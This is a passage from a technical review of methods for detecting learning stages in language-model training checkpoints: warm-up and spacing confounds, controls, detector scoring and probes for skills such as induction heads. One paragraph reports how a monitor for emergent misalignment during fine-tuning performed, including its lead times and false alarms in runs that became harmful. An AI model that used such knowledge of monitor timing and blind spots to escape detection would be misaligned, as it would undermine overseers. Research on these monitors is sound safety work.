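The gaps between Pythia's checkpoints keep doubling up to step 512, so a detector that compares neighbouring checkpoints will measure larger and larger changes early on, even in a model that changes at a constant rate. The measured changes stop growing once the spacing becomes constant at step 1,000, which creates a bend there without any change in learning.

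The warm-up creates another bend in nearly the same place. It probably lasts 1% of the run, or 1,430 steps, though this can be checked in the public configuration files. Van der Wal and colleagues put its end at around step 2,000, which is the first available checkpoint after step 1,430. The table shows how far a model would move between neighbouring checkpoints if it moved steadily in one direction. In the third column, it moves one unit per step. In the fourth, its speed is proportional to the learning rate and reaches one unit per step after 1,430 steps.

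| Checkpoints compared | Gap in steps | Distance at constant speed | Distance with warm-up | Distance with warm-up, divided by gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 and 256 | 128 | 128 | 17 | 0.13 |
| 256 and 512 | 256 | 256 | 69 | 0.27 |
| 512 and 1,000 | 488 | 488 | 258 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 and 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 935 | 0.94 |
| 2,000 and 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 |

Both distances rise quickly and then level off, although nothing in the example represents a new skill. Dividing by the gap between checkpoints removes the effect of spacing, but the last column still rises until the warm-up ends. Dividing instead by the sum of the learning rates over the interval removes the effects of both spacing and warm-up.

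Induction heads form in the same period. Tigges and co-workers found that several other kinds of attention head also form then, between 2 and 10 billion tokens (about steps 1,000 to 5,000), in Pythia models of different sizes. The warm-up doesn't explain the induction heads, because Olsson and colleagues found that they also formed in models where no scheduled change happened at the same time. But a skill-agnostic detector that reports a boundary near step 1,000 or 2,000 in Pythia may have responded to the end of warm-up, the change in checkpoint spacing or the formation of these heads. Comparing the ten seeds in PolyPythias doesn't help to separate these causes, because every run uses the same schedule and saves checkpoints at the same steps.

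An analyst could separate them by training a 70-million-parameter Pythia model with a warm-up of 5,000 steps and saving a checkpoint every 100 steps. The longer warm-up would slow early learning, so the induction heads would probably form later. If progress depends on the sum of the learning rates so far, whatever happened at step 1,430 in the original run would happen at about step 2,700, still well before the new warm-up ended. A boundary caused by the end of warm-up would appear at step 5,000, and one caused by the original checkpoint spacing would disappear. Based on the training times in *Pythia*, 10,000 steps would take about 36 hours on a single A100 GPU.

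Other checkpoint grids also change spacing. The models in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) have checkpoints every 100 steps up to step 10,000, every 500 up to step 50,000, and every 2,000 after that. If the models moved at a steady rate, the distance between neighbouring checkpoints would jump fivefold at step 10,000 and fourfold at step 50,000. The warm-up ends at step 1,000, well away from both changes in spacing, so these runs are better suited to separating the effect of warm-up from that of checkpoint spacing.

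Measuring only some of the checkpoints creates another grid. Van der Wal and colleagues describe a change between learning phases at around step 10,000, but they measured accuracy at steps 1,000, 3,000 and 13,000 and then every 10,000 steps. Their accuracy curves can't show whether the change happened at step 4,000 or step 12,000.

### Loss spikes and restarts

Loss spikes are another common source of false boundaries. A jump-in-level detector may place one changepoint where the loss shoots up and another where it recovers, even though the model has returned to its state before the spike. Aksenova and colleagues saw several gradient spikes while training MiniLingua and considered them harmless because training recovered quickly. But in the two outlier runs of PolyPythias, a boundary at a loss spike can mark a lasting change, though one specific to those runs rather than part of normal training.

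Developers' responses to instability can also affect the loss curve. When training of the BLOOM models diverged, the developers went back to an earlier point and skipped the sequences that had caused the problem. *Pythia* notes that this left small, undocumented differences in the data. A published loss curve from such a run may join two attempts at training, so an analyst should compare any sudden change with the restart log, if there is one.

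### Controls for recipe and spacing

The controls below are in rough order of cost. The first three need no new training.

| Control | What it can reveal | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Run the detector on a smooth artificial series | Boundaries that the method or the checkpoint grid creates | The series needs realistic trends and noise |
| Resample to even spacing | Bends caused by a change in spacing | It discards many checkpoints |
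| Divide distances by spacing | The same, without discarding checkpoints | The correct divisor depends on how the model moves |
| Branch at a constant learning rate | Effects of the later schedule | A sudden change of rate can cause its own disturbance |
| Repeat with another seed | Accidents of one run | The recipe stays the same |
| Repeat with another schedule | Boundaries that move with the learning rate | Learning itself may also speed up or slow down |

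To make the artificial series, the analyst would sample a smooth curve at the real checkpoint steps and add noise with the same autocorrelation as the original measurements. The curve should include the effect of the learning-rate schedule, since a straight line would miss the warm-up. Running the detector on many such series would show which boundaries appear without any stages, and would also reveal the false HMM states that smooth drift creates.

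An analyst can resample checkpoints at even steps or even ratios. For Pythia, even steps mean starting at step 1,000, which removes the period of most interest. Even ratios keep that period by using steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on up to 128,000. This gives 18 checkpoints, each at roughly double the step of the one before. Steady movement then produces distances between checkpoints that keep doubling, so the analyst should look for departures from doubling instead of from a constant distance.

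Dividing the distance between two checkpoints by the number of steps between them is correct only if the weights move steadily in one direction. If the weights wander randomly, the right divisor is the square root of the number of steps. If the distances are mostly measurement noise, dividing them can create a false trend. For example, if checkpoints are one step apart early in training and 1,000 steps apart later, a constant noise distance of 1 would become 1 per step early and 0.001 per step later, as if the model had been changing a thousand times faster at the start.

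*Latent Taxonomies* (2026), which studies how models generalise properties from one thing to another, branched training from different checkpoints and continued each branch at the same fixed learning rate (0.0003 for the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and 0.0004 for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model). This keeps differences in the scheduled rate from affecting the comparison between checkpoints. Late in a cosine schedule, however, the fixed rate may be higher than the original one, and the jump could temporarily raise the loss. To test a particular boundary, it would be better to branch shortly before it and hold the rate at its current value. If the boundary still appears at the same step, the later schedule didn't cause it.

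The developers of Pythia trained its largest models, with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, first with one learning-rate schedule and then again with another, and both versions are public. The learning rate fell to zero in the first version and to 10% of its peak in the second, so nine-tenths of the way through training it was about five times as high in the second. The retraining also included a few other small changes, so a difference between the versions wouldn't prove that the schedule caused it. But if a late boundary appeared at the same step in both, it would be unlikely to come from the end of the schedule.

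## How well do detectors find transitions whose timing is known?

Controls for the training recipe and the checkpoint grid can expose false boundaries, but testing whether a detector finds real ones requires runs in which the timing of a transition is known independently of the detector. Good testbeds of this kind exist, but researchers have tried few detectors on them. In one comparison of five measures, three changed before the model learned each hard skill. This is much weaker evidence for those measures than it seems, because the end of the learning-rate warm-up also came before each of those skills.

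The timing of a transition can be known in several ways. A planned change in the data happens at an exact step, although developers often change the learning rate at the same step. An analyst can test every checkpoint directly for a circuit such as an induction head. A task with separately scored parts has an accuracy curve for each part. For some artificial languages, theory predicts the loss at each stage of learning.

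### Grammars with calculable losses

Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, trained a five-layer transformer on sentences from an artificial grammar. Each sentence starts as one root symbol. A rule replaces the root with a pair of symbols, further rules replace each of those with a pair, and after five levels the sentence has 32 tokens. Every level has $v = 32$ possible symbols, and each symbol has $m = 8$ rules.

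A model that has learned only the lowest $d$ levels treats each block of $2^d$ tokens as independent of the others. Generating a block takes one choice among $v$ symbols at the top and one choice among $m$ rules at each of $2^d - 1$ branching points. The best possible loss per token is therefore

$$\frac{\ln v + (2^d-1)\ln m}{2^d} = \ln m + \frac{\ln v - \ln m}{2^d}$$

Cagnetta and Acevedo also calculated the loss on the last token of the sentence, which depends most on the deeper levels. The table compares the calculated losses, in nats, with those measured at one checkpoint from each plateau.

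| Levels learned | Step | Loss per token: theory, measured | Last-token loss: theory, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,048 | 2.426, 2.431 | 0.945, 0.990 |
| 3 | 23,552 | 2.253, 2.256 | 0.387, 0.392 |
| 4 | 93,184 | 2.166, 2.166 | 0.201, 0.202 |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 2.123, 2.124 | 0.156, 0.156 |

The match is very close, but the first level is missing from the table. The model passed that stage within a few hundred steps, without a visible plateau, so a detector that looks for plateaus would miss it. The later stages are hard to detect because, according to the formula, each drop in the loss per token is half the size of the one before, from 0.69 nats for the first level to 0.04 for the fifth. With the squared-distance cost, a jump half as large needs about four times as many readings to justify a cut.

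The theory predicts loss values but not the steps at which the model reaches them. An analyst could date a transition by the step at which the last-token loss crosses the midpoint between two predicted values, such as 0.666 for the transition from two levels to three. These dates are best suited to testing detectors that use weights or activations, because a loss-based detector would be analysing the same curve that supplied the date. The warm-up lasted only eight steps, so it can't be confused with any later transition. The results come from one run on one grammar.

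Even with known dates, a detector that uses activations may seem late. Cagnetta and Acevedo measured the similarity between a layer's activations at different positions in a sentence. Activations at positions under the same hidden symbol become more similar once the network carries that symbol along the sentence. In their appendix, they report that in the fourth layer this happens one stage after the loss shows that the model has learned the symbol, although their introduction says it happens precisely when the model discovers the symbol. A detector could date the change in activations correctly and still miss the transition in the loss by thousands of steps, or appear to match the next one.

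Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, used a grammar in which a rule can replace a symbol with either two or three others. The last few tokens of a sentence don't always reveal which kind of rule produced them. The model first learns three-token statistics but confuses the two kinds of rule. It then learns to tell them apart, and finally learns the second and third levels of the grammar. For the first two of these stages, the predicted losses are about

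$$\ln(vf) + (1-f)\ln 2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ln(vf)$$

where $v = 8$ is the number of symbols and $f = 1/4$ is the share of possible combinations that the grammar allows. This gives 1.21 and 0.69 nats. Both formulas assume that $vf$ is large, and here it is only 2. Parley considers the first accurate enough at this size, but the expressions from which Parley derives them give about 1.30 and 0.91. A benchmark should therefore calculate the losses for the actual grammar.

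In Parley's set-up, each stage can also be dated with probes for the hidden symbols, and a new symbol did become readable at each of the later stages. Three-layer transformers never reached the final loss, even after about 10 million steps and with several optimiser settings, so their runs could serve as a control to check whether a detector reports the last transition when it doesn't happen.

### Tasks with separately scored parts

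Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025), in *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, trained a transformer with about 2 million parameters on puzzles about stones and potions. Each puzzle uses eight of 108 possible stones, and each potion turns one stone into another. The model sees the effects of some potions and has to work out the effects of a pair it hasn't seen. Without that pair, the eight stones fall into two unconnected halves, and the answer is always in the half that doesn't contain the starting stone. Accuracy is then a product of three scores:

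$$P(\text{one of the eight}) \times P(\text{correct half}) \times P(\text{exact stone})$$

Each later score counts only the predictions that were right on the earlier scores. The first score rose between about epochs 20 and 100, the third between 100 and 240, and the second between 220 and 320. The last two ranges overlap, so a fair test would allow a range of epochs for each transition.

The scores also show a change that cannot be seen in total accuracy. During the second stage, the model learned that the answer is always a neighbour of the starting stone. Two of the three neighbours are in the wrong half, so the correct-half score fell below its chance level of 50%. Choosing among the neighbours at random would raise total accuracy from 12.5% to 33% but lower the correct-half score to 33%.

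The date of a stage also depends on the test inputs. When Saha and colleagues tested the same checkpoints with one feature of the starting stone hidden, the correct-half score was ahead of the exact-stone score.

This task is especially useful because an analyst can move a transition without changing the learning-rate schedule. In another version, the model saw only the combined effects of several potions and had to infer the effect of one. Longer potion sequences delayed the later stages, so a detector that responds to learning rather than to the schedule should detect those stages later. Some runs never reached the later stages and could serve as controls. However, Saha and colleagues based their main analysis on the earliest-converging run for each seed, so other runs may have less distinct stages.

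Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, scored seven skills at each checkpoint of a four-layer transformer trained to complete equations whose symbols change meaning from one sequence to the next. The model first learned where the equals signs and commas go, then which symbols belong together, and then how to copy the answer from a repeated equation. Learning these skills coincided with distinct changes in the loss. The next two skills, recognising an element that leaves others unchanged and ruling out impossible answers, improved gradually and together, so they have no single correct date. A benchmark that assigned them one would penalise a detector for correctly reporting a gradual change.

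Researchers could also date the copying skill by studying its circuit. In the trained model, Todd and colleagues took the output of one attention head from a sequence with a repeated equation and inserted it into a sequence without one. This raised the probability of the copied answer by 0.91 on average, and no other head had an effect above 0.08. Repeating the experiment at every checkpoint would show when that head began to copy, without relying on the loss.

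### Which measures change before a skill appears?

Jayadev Billa's *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* compares several measures on the same runs. Billa trained six transformers, with 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, which gives 144 combinations of model, task and level. The tasks included copying, sorting, addition and multiplication, and each model learned all eight at the same time. Most runs had 206 or 256 checkpoints, but the largest model's run stopped early and had 117.

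Billa counted a skill as acquired at the first of three consecutive checkpoints with at least 50% accuracy. By this definition, the models acquired 142 of the 144 skills, between steps 100 and 56,000. Billa then checked whether each measure's characteristic change came before the skill was acquired. The table shows the results for the smallest model on the three hard tasks, which are addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication. The model acquired eight of the nine levels in these tasks.

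| Measure | Changed before the skill | Behaviour of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| RankMe | 8 of 8 | Fell early, then recovered |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 8 of 8 | Swung widely between checkpoints |
| Rank of the gradient covariance | 8 of 8 | Noisy |
| Effective rank of the gradients | 3 of 8 | Usually reached its minimum too late |
| Local learning coefficient | No distinct change | Peaked near step 400, then declined |

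Billa concludes that RankMe is the only reliable advance signal of the five, but its perfect score follows almost automatically from the definitions. RankMe's characteristic change is its minimum, which came in roughly the first 1,000 steps for every task, and the hard tasks are the ones that the models took thousands of steps to learn. The end of warm-up also scores 8 out of 8, because it came at step 1,000 and the smallest model acquired the eight hard skills between steps 1,600 and 16,000.

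Repeating the experiment doesn't remove this problem. Billa found no exceptions in 54 combinations of hard task, model size and seed. But in the main runs, every model acquired the middle level of every hard task after step 2,500, so the end of warm-up would have had no exceptions there either. Elsewhere, the paper reports a success rate of 89% for the models with 25 million and 85 million parameters. That figure probably includes all three levels, since those models learned one-digit multiplication within the first 1,000 steps.

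A useful warning should also be absent when a model never learns the skill. RankMe fell for every task in every model, including multiplication in the smallest model, which never learned the hardest multiplication level. The problem is clearer in Pythia. On a set of logical-deduction problems, RankMe reached its minimum at step 32 in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy was 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at the end of training. Billa counts this as a lead of about 49,000 steps. But RankMe also reached its minimum at step 32 in the 410-million-parameter model, whose accuracy never exceeded 28% and later fell to 4%.

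The depth of RankMe's fall is also a weak indicator of timing. It separates hard tasks from easy ones, but within each group it predicts the order of acquisition no better than chance.

The result also depends on how Billa dated the skills. If we instead date a skill by the midpoint of the rise in the correct answer's log-probability, RankMe's minimum still precedes all the hard skills in the smallest model, but only 22% of them in the 85-million-parameter model. Billa objects that accuracy is usually below 15% at that point, so the model can't yet do the task. That is a good reason to prefer accuracy for judging whether a model has a usable skill, but a weaker one for judging when learning began.

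The result for the local learning coefficient is also uncertain. Billa's text describes an early peak and a continuous decline, but a figure caption describes the coefficient rising together with accuracy on modular arithmetic. The sampler's pull towards the checkpoint was 100 times as strong as in Hoogland and colleagues' language model, so the estimates may have captured only the steepest directions.

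### Scoring a detector

A detector's score should include how many known transitions it finds, how many false boundaries it reports and how far its dates are from the correct ones. The analyst has to choose a tolerance in advance, meaning the greatest distance at which a boundary still counts as a match. *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms* (2026), a paper from fusion research, uses a strict rule that would also suit stage detection. Each event can earn credit for only one alarm, and every duplicate counts as false. With $TP$ correct matches, $FP$ false boundaries and $FN$ missed transitions, the usual scores are

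$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}$$

Suppose a run has three known transitions and a detector reports five boundaries. Two are close to the first transition, one is close to the second, and the other two are not close to any. Only one of the two boundaries near the first transition counts as a match, so there are two matches, three false boundaries and one missed transition. Precision is 0.40, recall is 0.67 and $F_1$ is 0.50.

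For a warning system, the fusion rule also counts late alarms as false. When the aim is to divide a finished run into stages, a boundary slightly after the transition may be as useful as one slightly before it. The analyst should then report how early or late each boundary is, because a detector that is always 500 steps late is easier to correct than one that is randomly 500 steps early or late.

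Lead time is the number of training steps from the alarm to the transition. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) reports a mean lead of 0.4 steps in 24 fine-tuning runs, but the alarm was early in only four. It was on time in 16 and late in four, so in most runs it gave no advance warning. Five checkpoints also counted as false positives, all of them in runs that became harmful rather than in the 12 that remained harmless. An alarm can therefore count as an error when each checkpoint is scored separately but as an early warning when the whole run is scored.

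Lead time also depends on the alarm's threshold. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, lower thresholds gave earlier alarms but more false ones. The paper calculates lead time only for successful alarms, as is common, so missed transitions don't lower the average. Its held-out test had five runs that grokked and 12 that didn't. Even if a detector raised no false alarms in those 12 runs, its underlying false-alarm rate could be as high as 22% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval).

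### How well would random boundaries do?

A generous tolerance can make random guesses look good. Suppose the tolerance is 10% of the time axis on either side of a transition. One random boundary then has a 20% chance of matching it and an 80% chance of missing. Five random boundaries all miss with probability $0.8^5$, or about 33%, so at least one matches with probability

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$$

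The table gives the chance of matching a given transition for other tolerances and numbers of boundaries, provided the transition isn't too close to either end of the run.

| Random boundaries | Tolerance of 10% | Tolerance of 5% | Tolerance of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 4% |
| 5 | 67% | 41% | 18% |
| 10 | 89% | 65% | 34% |

The detector in the example above placed five boundaries and found two of the three transitions. At a tolerance of 10%, five random boundaries would also find two on average. Finding all three would be better evidence, but random boundaries would still do that 24% of the time if the three tolerance windows don't overlap.

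The choice of axis matters here too. Cagnetta and Acevedo's run lasted 1,048,576 steps, so 10% of a linear axis is about 105,000 steps. The model had learned the first four levels of the grammar by step 93,184, so a boundary anywhere up to that step would be within the tolerance of all four transitions, which makes the test almost worthless. A logarithmic axis from step 1 has 20 doublings, so a 10% tolerance accepts any step from a quarter of the correct one to four times it. This is still loose, but it separates some of the transitions.

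Uniformly random boundaries are also too easy to beat if most transitions happen early. A detector that always reported step 1,000 would do well on many small models without measuring anything. A stricter test is to score the boundaries found in one run against the known transition times from another. If the score is about the same as it was against the original run, the detector has only captured the typical timing. The potion task suits this test because longer sequences move the later transitions.

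### What researchers have tested so far

Billa's study doesn't cover changepoint analysis of the loss, hidden Markov models or comparisons of output distributions. The evidence for those methods and most others comes from separate sets of runs with different definitions of success, so the results can't be used to rank the methods. The table shows what each method's results have to be checked against.

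| Method | Source of the correct answer | Evidence about false boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| PELT in *The Ignition Index* | No independent date | No controls |
| Hu and colleagues' hidden Markov model | Accuracy in grokking runs | Five states on CIFAR-100, despite smooth learning |
| POLCA | Known carries in addition, but no known date | No controls |
| Hennick and Corlouer's loss covariances | Grokking, induction heads and other transitions | No false-alarm rate |
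| Prakash and Martin's use of α | Accuracy, which also set the time windows | α levelled off near 2 in a run without a large collapse |
| Xu's ratio of update eigenvalues | Test accuracy | No alarms in 15 controls, all without weight decay |
| Hoogland and colleagues' use of the LLC | Behaviour, which they examined after setting the boundaries | No controls |
| Activation similarity in Bayazit and colleagues | Grammar accuracy, which also helped choose the checkpoints | No controls |
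| Arnold and colleagues' output score | A prompt whose answer changes at 42 | Fairly flat scores away from 42 |
| RankMe in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* | Task accuracy | The same fall when a model never learned the task |

In several rows, the correct answer depends partly on the method, so agreement between the two can't count as a successful detection. Arnold and colleagues' test avoids this problem but didn't involve a change during training.

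Small models would be enough for a direct comparison. Billa estimates that repeating the smallest model's run with RankMe takes about one GPU-hour, and the potion task uses a transformer of 2 million parameters. An analyst could save frequent checkpoints from ten seeds of each task, along with runs that never reach the last stage. They could then choose every detector's settings on half of the seeds and measure its hit rate, timing errors and false alarms on the other half.

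## When does a test for a specific skill do better?

Most of the known dates in the previous section came from testing each checkpoint for one ability or circuit. This kind of test works best when the analyst can name the skill and knows what it depends on, because it can then show progress that the loss doesn't. But it can also give wrong dates.

### What a probe needs

A probe-based method needs a target to measure, a score for each checkpoint, and a rule for deciding from the scores when in training the change happened. The analyst can measure a behaviour, such as accuracy on a set of sums, or a mechanism inside the network. A score that improves gradually before the behaviour changes abruptly is called a progress measure.

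The model case is the work of Nanda and colleagues on addition modulo 113. Their network scores each possible answer $c$ with waves of the form

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a+b-c)\right)$$

which are highest when $c$ is correct. It uses five values of $k$, the key frequencies that define restricted and excluded loss. Removing any one of the five from the finished network's outputs raised its loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%. The two measures therefore track a mechanism that the network really uses, which is more than most probes can show.

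Researchers must analyse the finished network first, and Barez and colleagues say most progress measures share this drawback. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledge that their measures apply to small networks on one task and can't predict when the test loss will drop.

### Does a circuit give more warning than the loss?

Researchers already know that induction heads rely on a head that attends to the previous token, so they can probe for that head during training. Howe compared such a probe with the training loss on the same 30 runs. These runs trained two-layer transformers, which differed only in their seeds, on an artificial language with repeated passages. The models began to copy repeated text reliably between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The probe raised an alarm when a head in the first layer began attending to the previous token. The loss alarm went off when the training loss fell below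 a threshold, which Howe chose with hindsight to make that alarm perform as well as possible.

Both alarms ranked the runs almost perfectly by when they would learn to copy, with a rank correlation of 0.977. But the probe alarm came a median of 975 steps before the transition and the loss alarm only 50, so the loss alarm mostly detected the transition as it happened. A loss threshold is about the simplest detector that doesn't target a specific skill, so one based on weights or activations might have done better.

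The probe worked because previous-token heads had no other use in this language. Howe then designed a language in which the previous token also helped with ordinary prediction. In 10 runs where the model had no way to learn copying, the head formed anyway and the probe gave 10 false alarms. Also requiring early signs of copying in the model's behaviour at the same checkpoint eliminated all of them. Halving the learning rate made the warning time 2.27 times as long, although across 80 runs the alarm consistently came about 84% of the way to the transition.

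The same probes date the formation of induction heads in Pythia more precisely. In five training runs of models with up to 410 million parameters, Howe found a previous-token head but almost no induction at step 512, and strong induction heads by step 1,000. The transition therefore came before the warm-up ended, which was at about step 1,430.

### Progress while the loss is flat

In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden progress on ten tasks, including binary addition and searching a graph. On several of them, the loss barely changed for a long time and then fell abruptly. At each stage, they trained linear classifiers to read the intermediate steps of a textbook algorithm, such as the carry in addition, from the network's activations. As a baseline, they trained the same classifiers on a network with random weights.

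Some of these steps became readable while the loss was still flat. Naidu and colleagues call them "quiet features" and suggest that learning one part of a calculation has little effect on the loss because a network needs all the parts before its answers improve.

To test whether the features mattered, they removed the corresponding directions from the activations. For 16-bit addition, removing the carry raised the test loss from less than a billionth to 0.03, while removing a random direction made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the finished network uses the carry, but weaker evidence about the plateau, because a loss that low means the network had already gone through the transition. Another quiet feature, a digit of the first number, made no difference for 16-bit addition but was essential for 32-bit addition.

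Many quiet features became harder to read after the loss had dropped, so a progress measure derived from the finished network could miss them. Deriving the measure from a textbook algorithm avoids this problem, but the network may use a different algorithm.

### How early can we find a circuit?

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tracked attention heads in three language models: Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion for each token. The test used random sequences containing a repeated pair of tokens. A head counted as an induction head if it gave the token to be copied at least 50 times as much attention as it typically gave other tokens.

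About two-thirds of the heads that passed at the end of training had already passed after 2% of training in Pythia, 0.3% in OLMo and 0.8% in OLMoE. These percentages are imprecise because the final circuits had only three or four heads. The Pythia figure also depends on the choice of checkpoints, since its main series skipped from step 512 to step 3,000. A separate check at step 1,000 found a head that already scored 125.

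A test can find most of the final heads early without identifying the final circuit, because some of the early heads later drop out. Xu found that only 29–33% of the heads that passed at first or at the end passed both times. The scores of OLMoE's two strongest early heads fell from above 150 to 3 or less.

Disabling one of those two heads at the end of training still lowered copying accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, from a baseline of only 4–5%. The head had switched to finding the earlier occurrence of the current token, which is another step in the same mechanism. An analyst relying on the score alone would have wrongly identified a point in training when the head left the circuit.

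By testing for several attention patterns, Xu also found a transition that a test for induction alone would have missed. Attention sinks are heads that attend mostly to the first token, regardless of the text. In OLMo, their share of all heads jumped from 7% at 117 billion tokens to 70% at 264 billion. This was more than ten times as far into training as the point where the induction circuit formed.

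### Dating 67 kinds of grammar

A good probe can still give inaccurate dates if the dating rule is poor. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (March 2026), Manna, Snyder and Tabor trained a 12-layer model on 100 million words. At each checkpoint, they compared its perplexity on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, using 1,000 pairs for each of 67 grammatical contrasts.

In 24 of the contrasts, the model favoured the ungrammatical sentences early and mostly continued to do so. One contrast pairs sentences like "Patrick is irritating to talk to" with ungrammatical ones like "Patrick is about to talk to". The paper suggests that the model follows word pairs, since "is about" is hundreds of times as common as "is irritating". The probe shows that the model learned the wrong preference, whereas a skill-agnostic detector could have shown at most that something changed.

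To date the changes, the paper applied CUSUM and the ruptures library to the gap in perplexity. The table shows the average dates.

| Preference | Contrasts | Average step, CUSUM | Average step, ruptures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct from early on | 34 | 7,351 | 6,234 |
| Wrong early, correct later | 9 | 20,367 | 6,994 |
| Wrong from early on | 24 | 5,542 | 6,798 |

The two methods disagree by more than 13,000 steps in the middle row. The paper prefers CUSUM because it separates the three groups more clearly. But the groups come from the same gap curves, so the clearer separation isn't an independent reason to trust CUSUM's dates.

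Another flaw in the version of CUSUM used here is that it picks the cut with the largest difference between the average gap before and after, without allowing for the number of readings on each side. On a steady slope with evenly spaced readings, every cut gives the same difference, so the date it gives depends only on noise. It tends to choose a cut near one end of the run, where one of the averages uses only a few readings and is therefore noisier.

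The average for the bottom row is step 5,542, but none of the 24 individual dates lies between steps 2,300 and 7,650. Eighteen are at step 2,300 or earlier, and five are at step 13,000 or later. The dates therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that grammatical structure forms around steps 5,000 to 7,000.

The ruptures dates are closer to that range, but they all fall on just five checkpoints between steps 3,450 and 9,750. This may be because ruptures, by default, tests only every fifth reading as a possible boundary. The results also come from only one seed, and the planned warm-up of 32,000 steps was longer than the period studied, so the learning rate was rising throughout.

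### Thresholds and all-or-nothing scores

Many probes date a skill to the first checkpoint that passes a threshold, which can make gradual learning look sudden. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability $p$. The whole answer is right with probability $p^{10}$, which is 3% when $p$ is 0.7 and 60% when $p$ is 0.95. If $p$ rises steadily, accuracy on whole answers stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly.

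Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used an all-or-nothing test on ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes. A model passed if its most likely next token correctly continued a repeated sequence. The training step at which models first passed varied widely between seeds. Larger models passed earlier on average, and some small models never passed. They also plotted the probability of the correct token, which has no threshold, and it also jumped between neighbouring checkpoints. So the test didn't create the sudden change, although the change could have taken most of the 1,000 steps between checkpoints.

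They saved computation with a binary search, which repeatedly tests the middle checkpoint and discards half of the remaining range. This finds when the model first learned a skill with about eight tests instead of 154, as long as the model never loses the skill. That condition held for their tasks, but it doesn't always. Howe found that the smallest Pythia model tested, with 70 million parameters, partly lost its induction heads late in training. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes networks that fall back below 95% accuracy long after grokking. In such a run, a binary search could find when the network recovered the skill instead of when it first learned it.

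The format of a test can also affect when a skill seems to emerge. *No Second Run* (2026) scored checkpoints on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, using several testing procedures, and the ranking of these procedures changed during training. A model may therefore appear to acquire a skill when it has only learned to answer in the expected format.

### Phases without a named skill

It is also possible to describe a model's behaviour in terms of simple statistics, without testing any one skill. Michaelov and colleagues do this by fitting a regression to the log-probabilities that a model gives to tens of thousands of words at each checkpoint:

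$$\log p(\text{word}) \approx aF + bG + cS + \text{constant}$$

$F$ is the logarithm of the word's frequency, $G$ is the logarithm of its 5-gram probability, and $S$ is its similarity in meaning to the context. The phases come from changes in the coefficients. In the first phase, $a$ rises from about zero to a peak. In the second, $a$ falls while $b$ rises, and in the third, both begin to level off.

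These phases are easier to interpret than the numbered states of a hidden Markov model, because the coefficients show which statistics the predictions follow. The peak in $a$ also marks a definite point in training, though the levelling-off does not. The same sequence appeared in every architecture tested, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one model.

The explained share reached 98% only in the best-fitting model, near the peak in $a$. In the other models it was as low as 86% at that point, and the share then fell sharply but stayed above half. It fell most in the largest Pythia models, which were also beginning to outperform the smaller ones on benchmarks. The regression therefore describes early training well but gives little information about the skills that develop later.

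### Combining a detector with targeted tests

Probes can miss whole transitions, such as the spread of attention sinks in OLMo. But a skill-agnostic detector can mark a boundary that nobody can interpret, as the local learning coefficient did with the last stage it found in Hoogland and colleagues' language model.

The methods also differ in how much computation and human effort they require. The loss needs no extra computation, and most probes only require running each checkpoint on a set of examples, but estimating the local learning coefficient takes many gradient steps per checkpoint. For a probe, working out what to measure often takes more effort than running it. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual analysis for a one-layer network, and to count false alarms, Howe trained 33 extra models that couldn't learn to copy.

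A common compromise is to use a skill-agnostic detector to find a candidate date, then run targeted tests on the checkpoints around it. Baherwani and colleagues ran a test of this kind, although they used a probe to find their dates. They copied the attention patterns of individual heads from the first checkpoint with the skill into the checkpoint before it. Copying the patterns of 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. But they had chosen the 16 heads with the largest effect on the same example, so some improvement was guaranteed. A fairer test would copy the same heads' patterns on new examples and compare the results with those from 16 random heads.

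Choosing tests after seeing the date causes the same problem. If each of 20 unrelated tests has a 10% chance of changing near any given date, at least one will match about 88% of the time, so a match is very weak evidence when the analyst reports only that test. With 67 grammatical contrasts whose ruptures dates fall on five checkpoints, a date at any of those checkpoints would be certain to match at least one contrast.

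The solution is to fix the tests and the allowed error in advance. Howe did this with a rule that copying would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The rule held in all 10 new runs of a wider model and in 9 of 10 in a new language. A test chosen after the analyst has seen the date can still suggest an explanation, but that explanation needs checking on another seed. This check can be quite strict because Baherwani and colleagues found that the same skill can appear at very different steps in different seeds. The change in the test score should move with the detected boundary from run to run.

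## Can stages be detected in the largest pretraining runs?

A stage boundary is much easier to believe if it reappears in a run with another seed, but developers seldom train their largest models twice. For these models, the lack of a second run is a bigger obstacle than compute, since most detectors would add at most a few percent to the compute used by a very large run. Published studies have also used models much smaller than the largest ones.

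### How large are the models studied so far?

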